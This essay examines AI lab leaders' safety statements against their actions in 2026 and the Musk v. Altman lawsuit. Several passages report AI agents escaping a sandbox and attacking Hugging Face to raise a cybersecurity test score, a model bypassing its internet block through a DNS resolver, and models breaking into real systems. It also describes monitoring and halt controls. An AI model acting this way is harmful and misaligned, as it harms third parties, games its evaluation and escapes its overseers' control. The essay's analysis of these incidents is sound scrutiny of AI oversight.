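The new conditions also leave the decision to stop with the people who would lose from it. Amodei writes in his November essay that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

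### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signers included Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

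The 2023 letter, mostly from people outside the leading laboratories, demanded an immediate halt. This letter came from inside those laboratories, but it asked for the means to slow down later, "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It didn't require any laboratory to change its plans. The signatures matter more as a public admission that the industry's leaders didn't think the industry could slow down by itself.

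Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "We must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked machines to take over the internet.

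His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which lets outsiders monitor the company but does not slow it down. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

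Amodei also said he had not supported a six-month pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. This fits what Anthropic wrote then about needing advanced models, and it is a good objection to a pause meant for technical research. But it does not account for governments, which might have used those six months to start on the monitoring tools and international agreements that he and other laboratory leaders were requesting in 2026.

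*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably, and Axios later reported that Hassabis also backed the call. Altman had already discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg story. The leaders of four competing companies, who had spent a decade citing one another as the reason to hurry, had now all said they would prefer to go more slowly, though saying so did not commit any of them to slow down unless the others did.

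Karpf, who has long criticised essays by technology executives, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But he noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went public in November, raising about $81 billion. Delaying the IPO would have been a much more expensive way to show concern than writing an essay, though it isn't obvious that a delay would have made AI safer.

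That month, in the second of his two essays, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and it would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

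Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that an Anthropic blog post in June had called for a global pause, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view. Either Axios simplified the post or Anthropic's position changed within five months.

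### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, first after the attack that had alarmed Amodei. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

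OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post was published, but other training continued. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitored.

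A second reason for caution was that OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says those rules committed OpenAI to pausing at that level. The wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is slightly weaker. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development". A laboratory without such safeguards would still have to stop until it had them, so OpenAI kept a written promise by pausing, at some expense.

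OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of that decision and was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company may have had other reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He still thought the effort was legitimate, as did Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had little reason to flatter him.

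The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites, to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to 25 September, but an OpenAI researcher wrote around then that this work "remains stopped", which supports the earlier date.

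*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, describes the changes OpenAI has since made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. If these controls work, they will matter more than the 11-day pause because they continue after it.

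*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI delayed a new version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The announcement was also well timed for publicity, as it came a day before technology executives met Trump to discuss AI. But a company that only wanted good publicity could have sought it without holding back a product.

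Together the two pauses lasted 25 days. OpenAI took both after its own systems had escaped, so they show that it responds to accidents but are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a prediction. Altman and Brockman now want shared limits that every developer must meet before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their post, in which OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The post does not specify where the first limit should be or how a laboratory would meet it.

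### Anthropic speeds up

Anthropic did not pause in August. It said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests after staff accidentally gave them internet access. The company had been more careful in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative".

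*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying the pace of Anthropic's progress, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

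Amodei called for a slowdown in the middle of this period. His proposed 90-day wait would be modest compared with the acceleration in METR's figure. If an improvement that used to take 12 months now takes six, adding 90 days would make it about nine, so progress would still be a third faster than before AI began to help. The figure doesn't show that he ignored his own advice, because models take months to develop and much of the acceleration came before September.

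METR's findings are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but it gave readers more reassurance than Anthropic's own researchers had.

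The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The company said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were ready or stop, but since February the company has had more freedom to decide for itself.

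Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR look. But it could remove confidential information from what METR published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible safety reason, but also what a company would say to protect its lead. Amodei had given bank inspectors as a model for his evaluators, and Karpf had objected in September that inspectors are effective because a government can punish the bank. METR could only tell the public that Anthropic had withheld evidence.

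The table puts the main statements beside what each laboratory did and what the statement cost the person or company making it.

| Date | Statement | Action | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic does not want to speed up capabilities | It kept Claude unreleased for months | Probably high: the chance to launch before ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | Musk signs the call for a six-month pause | He had just registered xAI, which released Grok in November | None: the pause would have held back his rivals |
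| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for licences | OpenAI resisted parts of Europe's law; Altman opposed approval before release in 2025 | Little: Congress passed no such law |
| 30 May 2023 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sign the extinction statement | Their laboratories went on developing larger models | Very little |
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises 20% of its computing to superalignment | The team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI closed it in May 2024 | High if kept, but OpenAI apparently didn't keep it |
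| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | It added safeguards in 2025 and dropped the general promise in February 2026 | Moderate: safeguards, but no pause |
| 28 July 2026 | Staff and founders sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Their companies endorsed it and kept building | Low |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities | It had stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold | Real: delayed research and extra computing |
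| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress | Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators and went ahead with its share sale | Moderate: outside scrutiny, but no delay |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI says it will resume only with more safeguards | It stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | Real, but short |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes a legal limit on speed | METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace | None yet, but high if it becomes law |

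## The emails as evidence in Musk v. Altman, 2024 to 2026

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. His lawyers alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. Under this agreement, OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity. It would open-source its technology unless there were safety reasons not to, and it could not keep secrets for commercial advantage. Musk said OpenAI had broken the agreement by hiding the design of GPT-4 and working for Microsoft's profit.

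Nobody had signed a contract called the "Founding Agreement". Musk's lawyers pieced it together from documents such as Altman's plan of June 2015, Musk's reply ("Agree on all") and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. These are better evidence that the founders agreed to create a nonprofit than that they agreed to open-source its technology. Altman had proposed that a foundation own the technology, but he had offered only "an ongoing conversation" about what to publish, and OpenAI promised open source in its certificate only "when applicable".

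The lawyers also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. GPT-4 was not AGI by the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

OpenAI replied on 5 March with the four emails in its first post, all later than the June 2015 exchange that Musk relied on. Musk's lawyers continued to look for early promises, while OpenAI looked for what Musk had proposed or accepted afterwards. A later email can show what people thought they had promised, even if it can't cancel the promise by itself. Musk's "Yup" of January 2016 was damaging because it showed him agreeing, little more than six months after "Agree on all", that OpenAI need not share its science.

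Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 without explanation, according to Fortune (2025).

### From 26 claims to two

On 5 August 2024 Musk sued again, this time in federal court. He now claimed that Altman had "feigned altruism" to win his support, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. By the end of the year he had added Microsoft as a defendant and was making 26 claims. Zilis and his company xAI joined him as plaintiffs.

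Musk's claim of a broken agreement required him to show that Altman had made a promise. His fraud claim also required him to show that Altman hadn't meant it at the time. The friendly emails of 2015 are little help, because Altman could have written the same words whether or not he was sincere. Musk's lawyers needed something that OpenAI's leaders had written when they didn't expect Musk to read it.

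Late in 2024 Musk asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025 but offered an early trial, according to O'Brien and Ortutay (2025). Fortune wrote that she had completely dismissed three of his four arguments, including one about antitrust law. She must have rejected the antitrust argument only as grounds for an injunction, because Musk's antitrust claims were still before her more than a year later.

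In April 2025 twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief against the conversion. They said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control as a selling point when it recruited staff. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred people who left from criticising the company. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The brief described what OpenAI told the people it hired, which the founders' emails don't cover. But it did little for Musk's legal case, because a promise to staff isn't a condition on his donations.

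The judge and Musk's own lawyers then cut the case down.

| Musk's claims | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| False advertising and breach of fiduciary duty | The judge dismissed them in May 2025 |
| Racketeering | The judge dismissed it in August 2025 |
| Fraud | It survived OpenAI's challenge in January 2026, and Musk dropped it in April |
| Breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment | Both went to trial, and the judge dismissed them as too late |
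| Microsoft's help with the breach | It went to trial with them and failed with them |
| Antitrust | Nobody has tried it; the judge sent it to a mediator in July 2026 |

OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of harassing the company and of making a "sham bid" in February 2025, when he and other investors offered about $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The judge let those claims go ahead, as Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported.

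In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the charitable trust claim and three others. Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing in January that there was "plenty of evidence" to take to a jury, according to the case history in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in her ruling she treated the evidence on the trust as unclear. A court holds a trial when the facts are in dispute, so her comment did not mean she thought Musk was right.

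Days before jury selection, Musk dropped his fraud claims. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, counted two of the original 26 claims still going to trial; others counted three by including the one against Microsoft. That left Musk to prove that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that OpenAI's leaders had used it for something else. He no longer had to prove that Altman was lying in 2015, so whether the founders had been sincere about AI's dangers, an issue throughout two years of filings, now mattered much less to the result.

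### Brockman's journal, quoted two ways

Musk's lawyers relied on passages from Brockman's private notes dated 6 November 2017, six weeks after the talks about a company had collapsed. Brockman and Sutskever were deciding how to respond to Musk, who wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, this meant giving Musk two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit agreement.

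In their January 2026 filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" and quoted four fragments of the notes as proof. OpenAI's reply quoted the fragments together with the lines around them.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer extract adds | Whom the addition helps |
|---|---|---|
| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Sutskever had just told Altman that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world" | OpenAI, slightly |
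| "[C]annot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | A statement to make instead: "right now we have these concerns" | OpenAI |
| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | The sentence ends "just without him" | OpenAI on the law, Musk on character |
| "[I]t'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from [Musk]" | It follows a meeting at which Musk was "super supportive of us trying" to raise donations | Neither |

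Context changes the meaning of the second fragment the most. In the notes, Brockman is explaining why he should not make a promise, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He then drafts a more honest statement, that he and Sutskever had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. Without this context, the fragment looks like part of a plan to deceive Musk. OpenAI says that nobody lied to Musk, because nobody ever told him they had accepted his terms.

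The third is harder for OpenAI to answer. Brockman thought that if they turned the laboratory into a for-profit company, Musk would be right to say they hadn't been honest with him. He seems to have meant keeping quiet. He can't have meant breaking a promise, since he was refusing to make one. OpenAI answers that he and Sutskever had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a company. But in the same post OpenAI admits that they "privately considered" removing Musk from the board. So Musk may well have known that they wanted a company, but not that they wanted one without him.

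Musk's lawyers ended the quotation at "the for profit", leaving out "just without him", which made Brockman seem to feel guilty about abandoning the charity. The full sentence is about his guilt over abandoning Musk, who two months earlier had been happy to form a company as long as he controlled it. That difference is important to a claim about a charity's purpose. However, the full sentence makes Brockman look less fair to a colleague than the fragment does.

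The line about stealing was the most useful one for Musk's lawyers. Brockman went on in his notes to call converting the nonprofit without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt", and sixteen months later OpenAI formed its capped-profit company without Musk. But by then Musk had resigned from the board and received a draft of the announcement. Whether this was still the act Brockman had condemned depends on how freely Musk left, which we can't determine from the notes.

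Brockman seems to have kept to his rule about wording. At the end of January 2018, twelve weeks after making these notes, he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, without saying it was committed to remaining one. The sentence was true, but a donor could easily have taken it for the promise Brockman had decided not to make.

The timing of the notes also weakened them as evidence for the claim that went to trial. Musk had stopped his regular donations that summer, so what Brockman wrote in November could show what Brockman wanted to do with OpenAI, but could hardly show the terms on which Musk had given the money in 2016.

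Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York have since asked for the journal too. In February 2026, OpenAI told the judge in that case that handing it over would be a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360. OpenAI had posted several pages of it on its website less than three weeks earlier.

### What Musk gave, and on what terms

A gift to a charity does not automatically create a trust that the giver can enforce. A hospital must spend a donation on its children's ward if the donor gave it for that purpose, but not if the donor gave it just because he admires the ward. Musk had to show that he had restricted his donations to a specific purpose.

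Musk's lawyers used two messages from 2015, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In his October reply, Musk said he did not want to fund the wrong thing. Some weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. OpenAI's lawyers answered that none of this was specific enough. One of them, Sarah Eddy, said in her closing argument that Musk had given his money without conditions and therefore "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

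Altman's message is better evidence for Musk than Musk's own, because a donor is entitled to rely on what a charity says it will do with his money. In his message, Musk expressed a worry but set no condition. In November 2015 he also told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, which is hard to reconcile with a gift made on the condition that there be no company.

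Accounts differ on how much Musk gave. His lawyers wrote in 2024 that he had given more than $44 million "in cash alone" in the first five years. At trial, both sides and most reporters used $38 million. Law360 reported $45 million on 7 January 2026 and $38 million nine days later, after the judge's ruling. The $44 million and $38 million figures probably cover different payments. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, by which time he had given about $38 million. But he kept paying OpenAI's rent after he left the board, and the larger figure covers payments up to 2020. Rent would account for some or all of the $6 million difference.

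The difference did not affect the verdict. Musk was seeking the gains OpenAI and Microsoft had made, rather than a refund. He asked for as much as $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had donated, and some reports put the figure at $150 billion. In April 2026 he said that any money should go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and asked the court to remove Altman from his post. OpenAI complained that this changed the case weeks before trial. The change made the suit look less selfish, although Musk owned a competitor that would have gained from the disruption.

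### Why the judge kept extinction out

Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into two phases, one on whether OpenAI was liable and another on what it should pay. In March she ruled that jurors would not hear evidence of Musk's ketamine use or of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into Altman's dismissal. She allowed evidence about xAI and about Musk's relationship with Zilis.

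The WilmerHale ruling probably hurt OpenAI. Musk's lawyers could tell jurors that the board had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, while OpenAI couldn't tell them that its outside lawyers had later found that his conduct did not require his removal.

The judge's firmest limit was on AI safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose account of AI risk had influenced the debate before OpenAI existed, was an expert witness for Musk. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that the judge wouldn't let him tell jurors that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, or use the word "extinction" at all, because she thought it would prejudice them. Some jurors sent in questions about AI safety, but she did not let the lawyers answer them, according to Law360.

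Her reason was that the jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's assets, and the probability of extinction has no bearing on that. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". A juror who believed that OpenAI might kill everyone could easily have voted against it whatever the law on trusts required. She also pointed out, when the jury was out of the room, that Musk was building a for-profit AI company "in the exact space". Any evidence that such companies were dangerous would have counted against his too.

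Musk's side had a reasonable answer on part of this. Altman had described the nonprofit's purpose as developing AI safely, so if OpenAI later neglected safety, it might have departed from the purpose Musk donated to support. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. But a court can decide whether a charity kept a promise to be careful without deciding how likely extinction is, so it was sensible to exclude Russell's opinion on that question. The refusal to let lawyers answer the jurors' questions is harder to defend.

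### The witnesses

Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April. He said he had helped found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google's closed, profit-driven DeepMind, and that Altman and Brockman had since stolen a charity. He also warned that AI could kill everyone, and the judge cut him off.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers compared Musk's warnings about AI with his conduct. They asked whether xAI had trained its model, Grok, by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Musk called this a general practice among AI companies. Pressed on whether he meant yes, he said, "Partly." Distillation is a way to catch up quickly, and Musk had signed a letter in 2023 asking AI developers to slow down, but his answer doesn't show that Grok is unsafe.

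They also brought up that Musk had called a young safety researcher a "jackass" at a meeting of all OpenAI's staff, after the researcher cautioned him that a race to build AGI could be unsafe. The incident matters more to the history of OpenAI than it did to the verdict, because nobody in the founders' early emails asks whether a new competitor would make the race more dangerous. The researcher raised that concern with Musk directly, and Musk didn't take it seriously. One outburst is weak evidence of what he usually thought, but it is consistent with the emails of 2016 to 2018, in which he repeatedly asked for faster progress.

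Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority. Musk's lawyers confronted him with journal notes about how he might make a billion dollars, and with his stake in OpenAI, by then worth about $30 billion. Many people want both to do good and to get rich. Better evidence than the notes that money affected Brockman's judgement is that he and Sutskever told Musk so in September 2017.

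David Schizer, another of Musk's experts, said that people who work for charities usually accept lower pay because they care about the cause. OpenAI's founders had assumed since their first job offers that AI researchers would not. If they were right, no nonprofit could have competed with Google for long, however sincere its leaders were.

Altman's evidence about Musk's wish for control matched OpenAI's published account. Molo spent much of his closing argument on Altman's credibility. He told the jurors that the defendants could not win unless they trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Eddy replied that no document and no other witness corroborated Musk, while "all the documents" corroborated Altman. That was an exaggeration, because Brockman's notes do not corroborate Altman, and Altman's own "pure play" message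 supports Musk's account of what he was told. But Eddy was mostly right about the 2017 negotiations. The emails show Musk asking for a majority of the shares and of the board in a company he wanted to form.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman, and that it accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo is important because he wrote it for fellow directors, not for a lawsuit. But he said he had taken much of it from another executive, Mira Murati, without checking it with the people involved, so he and Murati should count as one source. He then resisted a second court-ordered deposition until the judge told him to "exercise more restraint".

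Of the former board members, Zilis knew the most about what Musk had known and when, which turned out to be the decisive question. She had been his go-between with OpenAI, but she was also the mother of four of his children and had been his co-plaintiff, so the jurors had reason to be careful with anything she said in his favour. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

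### A verdict about dates

The nine jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

A claimant generally has a fixed period to sue, starting when he knew, or had good reason to know, about the wrong. Musk had three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which means keeping gains that it would be unfair to keep. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was too late if its period began before 5 August 2021, and the second if its period began before 5 August 2022.

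OpenAI had twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case on this ground. She refused both times because the parties disagreed about the facts, according to Daily Journal. Musk said the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, or at least that he didn't know of it until then. OpenAI said he had stopped donating in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company openly in 2019.

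The documents give Musk some support, but they also show that he had known about the capped-profit company for years. In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was a "bait and switch", which suggests he had just discovered something. Altman replied that OpenAI had offered him shares when it created the capped-profit company. Zilis had briefed Musk on the plans in 2018, and Altman had emailed him the announcement before publishing it in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is close to the complaint he later took to court. He wrote this more than ten months before the earlier of the two deadlines.

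Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say which of these persuaded them. The verdict was reasonable on this evidence. Both sides had spent two years searching the emails for what the founders intended, but the dates were probably the most useful part of many of them.

The jury was advisory, meaning its verdict guides the judge but does not bind her. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She said a short written ruling would follow. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the court as dismissing the claims "as untimely".

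Musk called the judge a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His criticism doesn't fit her record in the case. If she had wanted to end his suit on a technicality, she could have done so before trial by granting one of OpenAI's two earlier requests.

### What nobody decided

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported. They did not decide:

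- whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust
- whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or had enriched themselves unfairly
- whether Microsoft had knowingly helped them
- whether Musk had "unclean hands", as OpenAI argued, because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business

A hearing on what OpenAI might have to pay was under way when the verdict arrived, and the judge stopped it.

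Both sides still overstated what the jury had decided. It found that Musk's claims were too old, which did not require it to decide whether they had merit. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but a finding about dates can't confirm anyone's motives. Savitt also acknowledged that the jury had not resolved whether his clients had stayed true to their mission. Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. That is equally wrong, because the jury never found that they had stolen it.

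Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's article reports only that announcement, although its headline says "appeals". Appeals courts usually wait until the trial court has resolved every claim in a case. Some claims here were still unresolved, so Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported eight days after the verdict that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else without a final judgment. The press coverage does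 not make clear whether she has issued her written ruling or whether Musk has filed his appeal.

Musk would have a difficult appeal. An appeals court does not hear the witnesses again, and it rarely overturns a finding of fact supported by substantial evidence. He would do better to argue that the judge made a legal mistake, for example in telling the jurors how to decide when the limitations period began. The exclusion of Russell's views on extinction is unlikely to help him, because those views could not have shown when Musk learned about Microsoft.

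Two other lawsuits between Musk's companies and OpenAI are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2026 a different judge, Rita Lin, dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not adequately shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them. An appeal in that case would not concern the charity. In Texas, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

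## How to interpret safety language from people who keep building

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's founders meant what they wrote about AI's dangers, a question the jury in Musk v. Altman did not have to decide. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed limits on advanced AI within hours of one another. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this to mean that the builders don't trust themselves, or each other, to control what they are making. Trump's adviser David Sacks saw it as an attempt to burden smaller competitors.

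Four main explanations could account for why people warn about a technology and keep building it. They may think others will build it anyway. They may think so partly because it suits them. They may find the warnings useful, or they may want to control the technology themselves.

### Sincere belief that AI was coming anyway

On this explanation, the builders mean what they say and rely on the counterfactual argument that others would build AI anyway, and less safely. Amodei defends this argument best in his November essay. He recalls that when he entered the field, people talked as if building AI carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was a mistake, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. A careful company could therefore leave the world safer than if it had never existed, partly by giving its rivals methods to copy. In September, Amodei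 had also said that staying out of AI development would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

If he is right about the builders' motives, we should expect them to express the same fears in private as in public, and to want to slow down whenever their rivals would too. Much of the record fits this. Altman told Musk privately in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop AI, and Brockman wrote in his 2018 "moral high ground" email that winning doesn't matter if everyone dies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026.

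In their published emails of 2015, the founders never asked whether a new laboratory would make everyone else hurry. This is harder to explain, because they had apparently heard the objection. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also recall advising Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger systems. Both are committed opponents of the laboratories, but their account is consistent with what Yudkowsky was arguing in public at the time.

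### Sincere belief bent by money, rivalry and status

People can honestly fear AI and still misjudge what to do about it, because continuing to build it also makes them richer and more important. The best evidence comes from Brockman and Sutskever, who admitted to Musk in September 2017 that the prospect of shares had stopped them from worrying about who would control the company.

If money and rivalry distort people's judgement, we should expect them to make nearly all close decisions in favour of continuing, to give milder warnings as their stake grows, and to weaken their promises as those become harder to keep. In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the dangers he listed for Congress in 2023 were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. In February 2026,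 when it had far more to lose from a pause than in 2023, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

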